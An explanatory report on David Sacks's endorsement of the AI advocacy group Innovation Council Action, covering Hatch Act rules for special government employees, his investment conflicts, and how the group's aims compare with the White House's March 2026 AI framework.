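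The Act also bans all political activity while an employee is on duty, in a federal building, in uniform or in a government vehicle. The Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information* gives as examples wearing a campaign button at work and posting on social media for or against a candidate. Away from work, most employees may donate, campaign for candidates and speak at rallies. Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Political Activities of Federal Employees*, they may also chair a political fundraising organisation, as long as somebody else asks for the money. Staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Council and some other bodies face stricter limits.

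Some senior White House staff are exempt from the on-duty ban because their jobs have no fixed hours. They may work on a campaign from their desks, but they may not raise money or use their official authority to influence the result. The exemption covers certain presidential appointees and staff paid by the Executive Office of the President, so an unpaid outside adviser would probably not qualify.

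In these rules, "political activity" means activity "directed toward the success or failure" of a political party, a candidate for partisan office or a "partisan political group". Advocating a policy doesn't count, so the Hatch Act would not apply if an official told a reporter during working hours that Congress should override state AI laws.

### Is Innovation Council Action a partisan political group?

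Innovation Council Action is neither a party nor a candidate, so praising it is political activity only if it is a partisan political group. Under the regulation, an organisation qualifies if it is affiliated with a party or candidate, if its founders organised it for a partisan purpose, or if it engages in partisan political activity.

Trump was not a candidate in 2026, so the group's support for him doesn't settle the question. Under guidance that the Office of Special Counsel reissued with its *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025), a person stops being a presidential candidate once the electoral vote has decided the result, on January 6 after the election. Promoting a sitting president's agenda is therefore not the same as promoting a candidate.

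A nonprofit that only lobbied for a national AI law would probably fall outside the definition. The regulation lets employees be active on questions that are not "specifically identified with a political party", and the proposed ban on state AI laws had opponents in both parties.

But Innovation Council Action announced that it would support some congressional candidates and oppose others. Candidates for Congress run for partisan office, so this spending would be political activity whichever party it helped. The Hatch Act regulation counts any group that engages in such activity as a partisan political group, with no minimum amount. Tax law allows a 501(c)(4) nonprofit to engage in politics as long as that isn't its primary activity. A group could therefore spend a third of its budget on elections, keep its 501(c)(4) status and still be a partisan political group under the regulation.

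Innovation Council Action could argue that it wasn't yet a partisan group, because it had only announced its election plans on March 29 and may not yet have spent anything on a candidate. That argument is weak because the definition also covers a group's purpose, and the group launched with a midterm budget. It could also argue that its stated test was support for Trump's AI agenda, while the regulation defines "partisan" as related to a political party. That argument would be stronger if the group had planned to help many Democrats. OSC doesn't appear to have published a view on the group, but a cautious government lawyer would have treated it as partisan from the start.

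### The exception for special government employees

The rules are much looser for special government employees. They must follow the Hatch Act restrictions when they are on duty, under 5 C.F.R. § 734.601 (FindLaw, *Employees who work on an irregular or occasional basis*). OSC reads this to mean that the restrictions apply only when they are doing government business. The regulation gives the example of a member of a special commission or task force who has no regular hours. That person may run for partisan office, which a regular employee may never do, but may campaign only when off duty.

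Without this exception, a scientist who advised an agency for ten days a year would have to avoid political fundraising for the other 355. But it also benefits people with far more influence, such as presidential advisers. An adviser with SGE status can host a fundraiser after work, while a full-time clerk at the Department of Agriculture can't forward a donation link even when off duty. As an off-duty SGE, Sacks could legally have hosted another fundraiser like the one he held for Trump in 2024.

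In June 2021, OSC advised that the Act applies to SGEs only while they are on duty, even if they exceed the 130-day limit. The dispute over how Sacks counted his days therefore doesn't affect whether his statement was legal.

It doesn't depend on pay either. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) has a separate opinion on unpaid SGEs, who can include members of government commissions, and section 734.601 doesn't distinguish them from paid ones. OSC's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinions* still lists both opinions.

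Pay matters a little in deciding when an SGE is on duty. Under the regulation, employees are on duty when they are in a pay status other than leave, or when they represent an agency in an official capacity. An unpaid adviser has no paid hours, so he or she is on duty only when acting for the government. Chairing a council meeting or giving an interview on the White House's behalf would count, whatever the day of the week.

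### Four kinds of adviser

Suppose Innovation Council Action is a partisan political group and a presidential adviser wants to help it. The adviser might praise the group, ask people to donate to it, or use an official title to promote it.

| Adviser | Praise the group | Ask for donations | Use an official title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Only off duty and away from federal buildings, unless exempt as senior White House staff | No | No |
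| SGE on government business | No, with the same possible exemption | No | No |
| The same SGE off duty | Yes | Yes | Risky |
| Adviser with no federal employment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using an official title is risky for an off-duty SGE. An SGE who praises the group as "the president's AI adviser" appears to be representing the government, and a person who represents the government is on duty. OSC could then apply the full set of restrictions, including the ban on using official authority to affect an election. A cautious SGE would speak as an investor or a podcast host.

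These Hatch Act restrictions don't apply to an adviser who isn't a federal employee. The regulation explicitly excludes independent contractors, who may wear a political button even while doing the government's work. The same reasoning would apply to a member of an advisory council who represents an industry and isn't a federal employee. This leaves a gap, since the public may take such a person's words as seriously as an official's.

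A donation request would also need to be explicit to break the rules, because the regulation defines "solicit" as expressly requesting a contribution. Praise from a well-connected adviser may well bring in donations, but it isn't soliciting, even if the adviser hopes for that result.

### How the rules apply to Sacks's statement

Sacks only praised the group. To show that he broke the Hatch Act, the Office of Special Counsel would need to establish that he was still a federal employee, that he was on duty when he made the statement, that the group was partisan, and that he meant his words to help it succeed.

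The last of these points is easier to prove than it looks. Sacks talked about Trump's "innovation agenda" and not about elections, but a statement can help a group without mentioning its election work. CREW made a similar argument in October about Kash Patel, the FBI director, who had discussed FBI operations on Fox News in the context of the coming election without expressly supporting a candidate or party. In *The Trump administration’s midterms Hatch Act violation rampage* (2026), CREW argued that the Act "does not require magic words". This is a watchdog's reading in a complaint, and OSC may not accept it, but it is reasonable. Sacks predicted that the new group would "play a critical role", so he presumably wants it to do well.

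It is harder to establish whether Sacks was on duty. The best evidence that he was is his use of "we", which most naturally means the administration. If Sacks was an SGE and the White House had asked him to welcome the group, he was representing the government and shouldn't have made the statement. But he had publicly given up the czar's job, and there is no sign that he used a government account or office. The outlets that called him a White House adviser chose that label themselves, so their descriptions don't show that he used the title.

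In July, Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked OSC to investigate Michael Stuart, a former general counsel of the health department, for endorsing two West Virginia politicians on his personal X account while in office. The complaint argued that he used the account in an official capacity. That case is stronger than one against Sacks would be, because Stuart was the department's top lawyer and named the people he wanted voters to re-elect.

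The date Sacks wrote his statement could also matter. It accompanied the group's announcement, so he may have supplied it several days before, when he was still czar. A statement he drafted at the White House and cleared with colleagues would be a much bigger problem than one he sent from his phone that Sunday. Emails between Sacks, Budowich and the White House would show which it was, but none are public.

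On the known facts, a violation is possible but unlikely. Sacks could have reduced the doubt by writing "I" instead of "we".

### The Tanden case

OSC's case against Neera Tanden, President Joe Biden's domestic policy adviser, also involved an adviser's public statements. On November 6, 2024, the day after the presidential election, OSC filed a complaint against her with the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal that hears federal employment cases.

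The Office of Special Counsel's *Complaint for Disciplinary Action* (2024) lists seven posts and reposts from Tanden's X account between July 28 and September 22 that asked for donations to Democratic candidates. The account had at least 350,000 followers. One was a video in which the actor Michael Keaton asked viewers to "spare $5, $10, $20" for Bob Casey's Senate campaign. On August 30, OSC told a White House lawyer that one of her posts was illegal, and she removed it by September 3. She shared the Keaton video on September 5 and three more appeals later that month.

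The White House replied that Tanden had deleted the posts once she learned of the problem and that most of what she had shared wasn't about fundraising, according to Government Executive (2024). It also questioned whether the board could discipline a White House commissioned officer, a senior aide formally commissioned by the president. OSC itself had written in 2021 that this raised "significant constitutional concerns".

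Tanden's case differs from Sacks's in the two ways that matter. She was a regular employee, so the fundraising ban applied to her at all times and on any account, and she shared direct requests for money for named candidates. Hampton Dellinger, who then led the Office of Special Counsel, treated such requests as a clear-cut violation in its *OSC Files Hatch Act Complaint Against Senior White House Official*. As a senior White House aide, Tanden was exempt from the on-duty ban and could probably have legally praised the same candidates in a personal capacity.

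No ruling or penalty in the case appears to be public. A penalty is unlikely because Tanden left the government with Biden in January 2025 and OSC changed its policy three months later. In its notes on that change, the agency mentions filing a case against a commissioned officer in 2024, but not how the case ended.

### Enforcement since April 2025

Trump fired Dellinger in early 2025. On April 25, OSC, under an acting head, withdrew Dellinger's policy of taking White House commissioned officers to the board. It would again report their violations to the president and recommend discipline. In *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025), OSC said it had followed this practice under several administrations and that a case before the board would conflict with the president's power to appoint his own staff.

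In practice, a president decides whether to punish aides for helping his own side. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) notes that presidents of both parties have almost never done more than counsel the employee. In 2019, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) recommended that Trump remove his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated Hatch Act violations, but he kept her.

It isn't clear that Sacks would benefit from this. If he held no presidential commission, OSC could take him to the board like any other employee. The board can remove employees from their jobs, bar them from federal employment for up to five years, or fine them up to $1,000, a maximum that rises with inflation. These penalties would matter little to a wealthy investor in an unpaid advisory post, although the finding itself would be embarrassing.

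He couldn't avoid a case by leaving the government either. In April 2025, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) stopped filing new cases against former employees while it waited for a ruling on whether the board could hear them. A judge at the board confirmed that it could, and OSC resumed such cases that December, according to its *OSC Issues New Hatch Act Advisory Opinion* (2025).

OSC received 694 Hatch Act complaints in fiscal year 2025 and resolved 711, compared with 458 received and 391 resolved the year before, according to Government Executive's *Office of Special Counsel resumes Hatch Act enforcement against former feds* (2025). Some of the increase is due to the presidential election, which fell in fiscal 2025.

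The Office of Special Counsel has mostly tried to punish junior employees. In August 2026, its *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (2026) announced cases against a postal worker and a Department of Veterans Affairs employee. Both had run for state legislatures and asked for donations despite warnings. The Veterans Affairs employee had resigned to run, lost the primary and then withdrawn the resignation. That employee had also made campaign flyers with the department's Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

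Complaints against senior officials have moved much more slowly. That same month, CREW's *Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees* (2026) listed six that OSC had not resolved. The one against Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was more than a year old. Four others, including those against Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the trade adviser Peter Navarro, were more than ten months old. CREW could find only one report since Trump's return in which OSC had concluded a case against a Senate-confirmed appointee, Martin O'Malley, who ran the Social Security Administration under Biden.

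OSC could fairly reply that running for office is an obvious violation, while deciding whether an official's television interview was partisan takes judgment. But that doesn't explain a year's delay, since the interviews are public and OSC finished the O'Malley case within seven months of the violation.

Hatch Act complaints continued as the election approached, and the latest targets in September were Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, according to *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up* (Newhouse, 2026). In October, Lutnick, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Brendan Carr, the head of the federal communications regulator, joined Trump at an Alaska rally for a Republican senator. *Trump Officials Are Hitting the Campaign Trail. Are They Allowed To?* (Greene, 2026) reported that legal experts and advocacy groups thought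 members of the administration had broken the Act. A week after the election, CREW (2026) asked OSC to confirm that Stephen Miller, one of Trump's closest aides, had repeatedly violated it, and argued that he should lose his job.

### Has anyone filed a complaint about Sacks?

No Hatch Act complaint over Sacks's statement appears to be public. He isn't one of the six officials in CREW's August letter, and the letter that Warren and her colleagues sent him in 2025 was about his working days. OSC receives hundreds of complaints a year and publicises only a few, so somebody may have filed one privately.

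The lack of a known complaint is weak evidence that the statement was legal, since OSC has not ruled on it. Watchdogs looked for violations all year and filed complaints over single interviews and posts, but they had much easier targets than two sentences from Sacks, who may not have been a federal employee.

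## Did Sacks have a conflict of interest in backing the group?

Sacks probably had a conflict of interest, in the ordinary sense of the term, when he welcomed Innovation Council Action. People have one when their private interests could sway a judgement that others rely on, even if they behave well and make no money. Sacks advised the president on technology, and at the last public count he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had hundreds of investments in companies with links to AI. The group he praised promised to fight for AI policies he had helped write. There is no evidence that he praised it to make money, or that he made any as a result.

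The objection to his statement has four premises:

1. Sacks helped write the Trump administration's AI policy.
2. He held investments that this policy could affect.
3. He promoted a group that planned to reward and punish lawmakers over the same policy.
4. The group hides its donors, so the public can't check whether he, or companies he has invested in, helped pay for it.

If all four are true, Sacks used his standing as a presidential adviser to promote a campaign that might enrich him, and voters couldn't tell how close he was to it.

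This argument is about ethics and doesn't depend on whether Sacks broke the Hatch Act. He probably didn't break the federal conflict-of-interest law by praising the group. That law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, and praising a private nonprofit isn't normally government work.

Sacks clearly shaped the policy. He and Michael Kratsios wrote the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, and he pressed several times for an order against state AI laws before Trump signed one that December. He also publicly promoted the group, in two sentences that named no candidate. His investments and his ties to the group are harder to establish.

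### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto-related assets after Trump chose him as czar. At least $85 million of that belonged to Sacks. He had owned Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, shares in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood, and stakes in crypto funds.

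Sacks kept some stakes in private companies, which are harder to sell. The largest were in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, and Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin. They made up about 2.5 percent and 1.1 percent of his total assets.

On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington gave Sacks a written ethics waiver that let him work on crypto policy despite these stakes. According to The Lever, it covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules and policies that affect a whole industry. Sacks could help write regulations for every company that stores cryptocurrency, but the waiver didn't allow him to work on a contract or investigation that involved only BitGo.

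The White House may grant such a waiver only if the official's financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect his or her work. Warrington argued that Sacks met this test because his remaining crypto investments were less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. He also acknowledged that Sacks would be able to affect their value, as Senator Warren pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

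Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, put Sacks's net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If his investment assets were about that large, even 3.8 percent of them would be $76 million.

Innovation Council Action campaigns on AI, so Sacks's AI holdings matter more here. Citing a memo about them that the White House posted on June 13, 2025, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was apparently selling his stakes in xAI, Meta and similar companies, which build the most advanced AI models or run the largest data centres. He also sold his stake in Amazon, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a story from NPR. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI, and he continued to make AI policy.

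Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, because the government was promising not to prosecute conduct that the conflict-of-interest law would normally forbid. She also said they were "aimed at" letting Sacks profit. The breadth of the waivers supports her comparison with a pardon, but it doesn't show what the White House intended.

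Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had "cost me a lot of money" rather than enriching him, because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. That may well be true, given how much AI companies have risen in value, but the objection is about the investments he kept.

Sacks has also said that the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) approved his waivers and considers him free of conflicts. This goes further than the crypto waiver does, since a waiver lets an official act despite a conflict. Warrington wrote that he had consulted OGE, as the law requires, but that the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier. In May 2025 Warren asked OGE what it had recommended and whether it had supported the waiver.

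It is unclear whether either waiver still covered Sacks when he welcomed the group, because by then he was only co-chair of PCAST. If that post makes him a special government employee, a looser test applies, under which the government can waive a conflict for an advisory committee member when its need for the member's services outweighs the risk. The *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025* (Warren and Stansbury, 2025) proposed holding committee chairs to the stricter test because they have much more influence than ordinary members.

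### The New York Times investigation

On November 30, 2025, the New York Times published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, the most detailed examination of Sacks's finances so far. Five reporters worked on it for about five months. They counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks or Craft, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. Of these, 449 were in companies with links to AI.

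"Links to AI" is a loose category. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* cites the investigation's count of 438 software or hardware companies that promote themselves as AI businesses or have AI in their names. If the 438 and the 449 are both part of the 708, at least 179 companies belong to both groups. Almost every technology start-up now claims to be an AI company, as Gizmodo notes, so the 449 probably include many ordinary software firms that have added an AI feature.

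The Times also reported that Sacks's public ethics filings omitted the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes and the dates he sold the others. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether his time in government made him richer or poorer, or check his claim that he lost money.

Besides his portfolio, the article described his part in easing limits on chip exports, which could bring Nvidia and other chipmakers up to $200 billion in new sales, and in a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. It also covered his support for a cryptocurrency law from which one of Craft's companies stood to gain, and how his government job raised his podcast's profile.

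One of its examples was Anduril, a defence company in Craft's portfolio. The AI Action Plan called for AI companies and the Pentagon to work more closely, and in September 2025 Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract to design prototype night-vision and augmented-reality equipment. An Anduril spokesperson said the company had been talking to the Army before the plan came out, which is plausible, since the contract came only about two months after the plan. Gizmodo was less convinced, arguing that Sacks's position made it hard to trust such decisions even if he had nothing to do with them.

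Sacks called the story a "nothing burger" and accused the Times of stringing together anecdotes that didn't support its headline. He had hired the defamation law firm Clare Locke and posted on X its four-page letter to the paper. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025), the lawyers wrote that Sacks had received separate ethics letters on AI and crypto and had taken every step OGE thought necessary. They denied that he had influenced government purchases or worked on AI policy without the proper ethics letter. They also said the Times had dropped a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that never took place.

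Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said Sacks had dealt with potential conflicts before he started and called his insights "an invaluable asset" to Trump's technology agenda. The Times said it remained confident in its reporting.

The investigation is strong evidence that Sacks had financial interests in the industry he was helping to regulate, but weaker evidence that he made any particular decision to benefit them. It came out four months before Innovation Council Action launched, so it couldn't have covered his support for the group.

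### Could the group's agenda have helped his investments?

The group wanted candidates who would deregulate AI and support Trump's plans, including a national law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen, who invests in start-ups as Sacks does, has called a patchwork of 50 state regimes a "startup killer". If he is right, Craft, which has hundreds of start-ups in its portfolio, should gain from a single national law. Sacks's own arguments for such a law make it hard for him to deny that Craft would benefit.

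But the gain might be small. Rules for advanced AI matter most to the companies that develop it, and Sacks said he was selling his shares in several of them. States have passed more than 100 AI laws, according to Michigan Public, and most deal with deepfakes or require companies to disclose how their models work. If Congress overrode these laws, a start-up that sells accounting software with a chatbot would save some legal fees, but so would thousands of its competitors.

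His holdings may also have changed between the Times count and his statement in March. In July 2026 the Revolving Door Project still listed Anduril and Replit, a start-up whose AI writes software, among Craft's investments, although Craft had exited BitGo earlier that year.

Sacks had an indirect financial interest in the group's success, but its size can't be determined from the public record. He may have held the same views without that interest. An investor who thinks regulation stifles new technology will tend both to buy shares in technology companies and to oppose regulation, so Sacks's investments are weak evidence of his motives.

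### The Utah filing

The best evidence that Sacks had a closer connection to the group came out on November 6, 2026, three days after the election. Hashim found that a recent corporate filing in Utah named the group's three directors as Mark Woolway, Brian Murray and Chris Applegate. Woolway is the president of Craft Ventures, and Murray is its chief operating officer and a partner.

Applegate appears to be the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. Vice President JD Vance named Applegate among his finance staff in 2022. By April 2026, Applegate was in charge of Vance's donor relationships, according to the New York Times.

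Neither Innovation Council Action nor the White House responded to Hashim's questions. Craft denied being a donor or involved, and its point that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity has some legal force. Directors owe their loyalty to the nonprofit when they act for it, regardless of who employs them, and many executives sit on the boards of charities unrelated to their firms. But Woolway and Murray are a majority of this board, and a nonprofit's board normally has the final say over its money and leadership. They also help run a firm that Sacks co-founded, and he had publicly praised the group, so he probably had something to do with their being on the board.

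Even so, the filing doesn't prove that Sacks or Craft controls the group, chose its directors or gave it money. Nor does Applegate's presence show that Vance had any part in it. Some nonprofit boards do little more than approve what the staff propose, and Budowich, who leads the group in public, may make most of the decisions.

The filing is recent, so it doesn't establish that Woolway and Murray were already directors when Sacks praised the group in March. If they were, he praised an organisation run by two close colleagues, and nobody told the public about the connection. If they joined later, he had less to disclose at the time, but their arrival would suggest that his ties to the group grew stronger after he endorsed it.

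Craft's denial also covers only the firm, so it doesn't rule out donations from Woolway, Murray or Sacks as individuals, or from the companies in Craft's portfolio.

Some of these questions have simple answers. Craft could say when its executives joined the board and whether Sacks asked them to. Sacks could say whether he has given or raised money for the group. The group's original incorporation papers should show who its first directors were. In its annual tax return for 2026, the group must list its directors and estimate the hours each worked.

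### The defence from precedent

Presidential advisers routinely promote the president's agenda, and it would be odd for them not to welcome outside groups that do the same. Earlier White Houses went further than Sacks did in March, and the two closest examples involve Democrats.

In July 2011 a spokesman for President Barack Obama's campaign promised that neither the president nor his aides would raise money for super PACs. The campaign reversed that position seven months later, when its manager, Jim Messina, announced that White House and Cabinet officials would speak at fundraising events for Priorities USA Action, a super PAC founded by two former White House aides. He argued that Democrats couldn't "unilaterally disarm" while Republican groups spent without limit.

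The Obama White House set its own limits. Officials would appear only for groups that disclosed their donors, and they wouldn't directly ask for money. Bowers (2012), in *Obama campaign says officials will now appear at super PAC fundraisers*, called the promise not to ask for money "a distinction without a difference", since most people would say that someone who speaks at a fundraiser is fundraising. By July 2012, David Plouffe, a senior adviser, was the only member of the administration who had attended one of these fundraisers, according to Roll Call's *Cabinet Members a Super PAC No-Show* (2012).

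The other example, from 2023, is closer to what Sacks did. Anita Dunn, a senior adviser to President Joe Biden, told the New York Times that Future Forward had "really earned its place as the pre-eminent super PAC" supporting Biden's agenda and re-election, according to The Maine Wire (2023). Like Sacks, she praised an outside group and tied it to the president's agenda. She had also consulted for the group before joining the White House, according to *Amid Ethics Scandal, Biden's Favorite Super PAC Taps White House Staffers*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon.

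Future Forward also had a dark-money problem. It received large sums from an affiliated nonprofit, which Fox News reported had taken tens of millions of dollars from an entity whose backers were unclear. Dunn was still working in the White House when she praised Future Forward, whereas Sacks had just given up his main government job. If advisers shouldn't promote groups with secret donors, Dunn's statement is at least as objectionable as his.

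Sacks's lawyers also mentioned Dunn in their letter to the Times, complaining that the paper had played down conflicts of interest among Democrats who served as special government employees. Dunn had been one earlier in Biden's presidency, and Warren and Stansbury note that she drew criticism for accepting a low salary that may have let her avoid disclosing her finances.

These precedents are good evidence that Sacks didn't break with normal practice by praising a political group, but they do less to answer the complaint about his investments. Priorities USA Action and Future Forward existed to re-elect a president, and their success wouldn't have changed the rules for one industry in particular. Innovation Council Action exists to change the rules for AI, an industry in which Sacks invests. The Obama White House also insisted that any group its officials helped must name its donors, a condition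 Innovation Council Action wouldn't have met.

Sacks's two sentences about Innovation Council Action were less troubling than his reported role in a crypto fundraiser. Warren wrote on May 5, 2025, that he was reportedly co-hosting a dinner for the crypto industry that evening, at $1.5 million a person, to raise money for a super PAC aligned with Trump. He was then the official in charge of crypto policy. If he went ahead, people with a direct interest in his decisions were paying a political group to spend an evening with him.

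### The defence from expertise

Sacks's supporters also argue that the government needs people who understand the technology, and that such people will nearly always have money in it. Shontell recalls a 2018 Senate hearing at which Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money, and she asks whether readers would prefer someone like Hatch to shape AI policy. Sacks told her that Washington had too many "Think Tank intellectuals" with no feel for how the industry works. After the Times story, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Marc Benioff of Salesforce defended him.

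This is a reasonable argument for hiring Sacks, even at some risk of favouritism, but the government could instead hire experienced engineers or former executives who have sold their shares. Shontell, who is broadly sympathetic to Sacks, also wants "radical transparency" from anyone so close to the president.

The argument is a much weaker justification for his support of Innovation Council Action. The White House needed his knowledge of AI to write good policy, but it didn't need him to promote a group that would campaign against lawmakers who disagreed. He could have kept advising Trump and stayed out of the midterms. If he still wanted to praise the group, he could have mentioned his AI investments and any ties between the group and Craft, so that readers could decide how much weight to give his praise.

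### Who has criticised what?

Almost all the public criticism of Sacks's ethics concerns his investments and his job as czar. No watchdog or ethics expert appears to have publicly criticised his endorsement of Innovation Council Action as a conflict of interest. The argument at the start of this section combines the complaints about his investments with later reporting on the group.

Sacks's investments have drawn plenty of criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to him or to the Office of Government Ethics about his interests in March, May and September 2025. In *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), she and seven colleagues called the 130-day limit on his work "critical, given the scale of your conflicts of interest", and her office noted that he was still a general partner at Craft Ventures. Public Citizen, a consumer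 watchdog, named him in an April 2025 report on special government employees with likely conflicts. After the Times investigation, Public Citizen called on him to resign and on Congress to investigate, in a statement carried by Common Dreams.

All of this came before he endorsed the group. The Revolving Door Project has published two long attacks on him since he stepped down as czar, and neither mentions Innovation Council Action. Hashim comes closest to criticising the endorsement, but treats it as a sign of Sacks's ties to the group and doesn't argue that it was improper.

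Critics may have thought that two sentences of praise were trivial compared with a portfolio of 708 investments. They also didn't know about Craft's link to the group's board, which became public only in November.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks's AI policies, told NPR in December 2025 that the conflicts of interest weren't his main objection. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he said. Bannon thought Sacks cared about the industry's growth and ignored public safety, an objection Sacks couldn't have resolved by selling all his shares.

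## How closely do the group's aims match the administration's AI policy?

Innovation Council Action said at its launch in March 2026 that it existed to promote the administration's AI policy, so its stated aims matched that policy almost exactly. By June they matched less closely. The administration was by then asking AI companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, while the group had promised to oppose candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. The two still shared their main goal, a federal law overriding most state AI laws, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

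### From the Action Plan to the March framework

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks wrote with Michael Kratsios, consisted mostly of tasks for federal agencies. It aimed, among other things, to speed up permits for data centres and increase their power supply. Fortune (2025) quoted Kratsios as saying that energy demand and supply in America "has to go up". The plan was fairly cautious on state laws. It directed agencies to avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules, but also called for the federal government not to interfere with "prudent" ones.

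In November 2025, Sacks and Steve Scalise, the second most senior Republican in the House, led an effort to put preemption of state AI rules into the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Congress has to pass that bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that would fail alone. Republican leaders dropped the preemption measure in early December.

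Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws, and told Sacks's office and Kratsios to draft recommendations for a national AI law. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

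The White House published those recommendations, known as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on March 20, 2026, nine days before the group launched. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the framework is a list of requests to Congress that is not binding and gives federal agencies no instructions.

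The Revolving Door Project gives Sacks's Action Plan and framework slightly too much credit for moving preemption to the front of the national debate. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

### What the framework would override

The White House wants Congress to stop states from doing three things:

- regulating how companies develop AI;
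- restricting the use of AI for an activity that would be legal without it;
- penalising a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law.

States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or punish fraud. They would also keep their zoning powers, including over where companies build data centres, and their control over how state agencies buy and use AI. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) summarises these exceptions.

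Congress would override a state law that makes the developers of the largest models publish safety plans, as California's does, because it regulates AI development. The state could still prosecute a criminal who cloned a voice to trick a pensioner, because fraud is illegal with or without AI. But the rule protecting developers would probably stop the state from fining the company whose model produced the voice.

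It is less clear whether the framework would allow a state law that requires employers to audit their hiring software. Hiring people is legal without AI, so the audit could count as a restriction on a lawful activity. CSET names employment and health care as areas where the framework's wording leaves this question open.

The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal regulator for AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own fields, and companies could try out products in "regulatory sandboxes", which usually means testing under lighter rules and official supervision. The framework's only recommendation on the dangers of the most advanced models is that national security agencies understand and plan for them. CSET infers that the administration would prefer Congress to ban states from regulating AI development and then leave the subject alone, which fits the rest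 of the document.

But the framework also recommends some new rules. Services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages and protect minors from sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would prevent the cost of data centres from raising household electricity bills and consider protecting people from unauthorised digital copies of themselves.

### How the group's aims compare

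Innovation Council Action published far less about policy than the White House did. Budowich told Fox News that Trump "built the framework" and that the group would make sure he didn't have to fight alone to win the AI race against China. "Framework" may refer to the March 20 document or to Trump's AI policy in general. The New York Times reported that the group planned a major advocacy push for the document, which supports the first reading. Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump's AI Agenda* (2026) reports that organisers planned to use "targeted messaging" as well as the scorecard.

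Other evidence suggests that the group had few policies of its own. Popular Information reported that its website in March was bare and featured material from the Trump White House. Hashim quotes its aim as "eliminating red tape" to help American AI innovation, which is generic Republican language on the subject.

The most revealing evidence is a set of web pages, which the group created and later took offline, that described concerns about job losses, data centres' energy use and AI safety as "hoaxes". Popular Information found them through Bing. The group may have decided that the pages were too blunt, or they may have been drafts that went online by mistake. They are therefore weaker evidence of its official position than Budowich's statements, but they suggest how somebody there wanted to argue.

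| Issue | March 2026 framework | Innovation Council Action |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Override most of them | Planned a push for the framework |
| New federal regulator | None | Opposes stricter AI rules in general |
| Child safety | Age checks and other duties for services minors use | No position reported |
| Data centres' energy use | Faster permits, with protection for household bills | "Hoax", on a deleted page |
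| Jobs | Training, and studies of how AI changes work | "Hoax", on a deleted page |
| AI safety | National security agencies should plan for advanced models | "Hoax", on a deleted page |
| China | American dominance in AI | Help Trump win the race |

The White House was more careful about energy, jobs and safety than the deleted pages were. It asked Congress to protect household electricity bills, which it would have had little reason to do if it regarded worries about data centres as a hoax. The framework needed votes from lawmakers whose constituents share these worries, while a group that writes for Trump's supporters has more freedom in what it says.

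### Is "deregulation" the right word?

Macias said the group wanted "deregulation", Transformer called its agenda "deregulatory", and The Daily Signal reported that it would spend its $100 million opposing AI regulation. Because the federal government had few binding AI rules to remove, deregulation here mostly means stopping states from regulating AI.

The framework is clearly deregulatory for companies that develop large models. It would free them from state rules on development and from some liability for what users do, while requiring little in return. Its effect on a company that runs a chatbot popular with teenagers is less clear, because that company would face new federal duties and still be subject to state child-protection laws.

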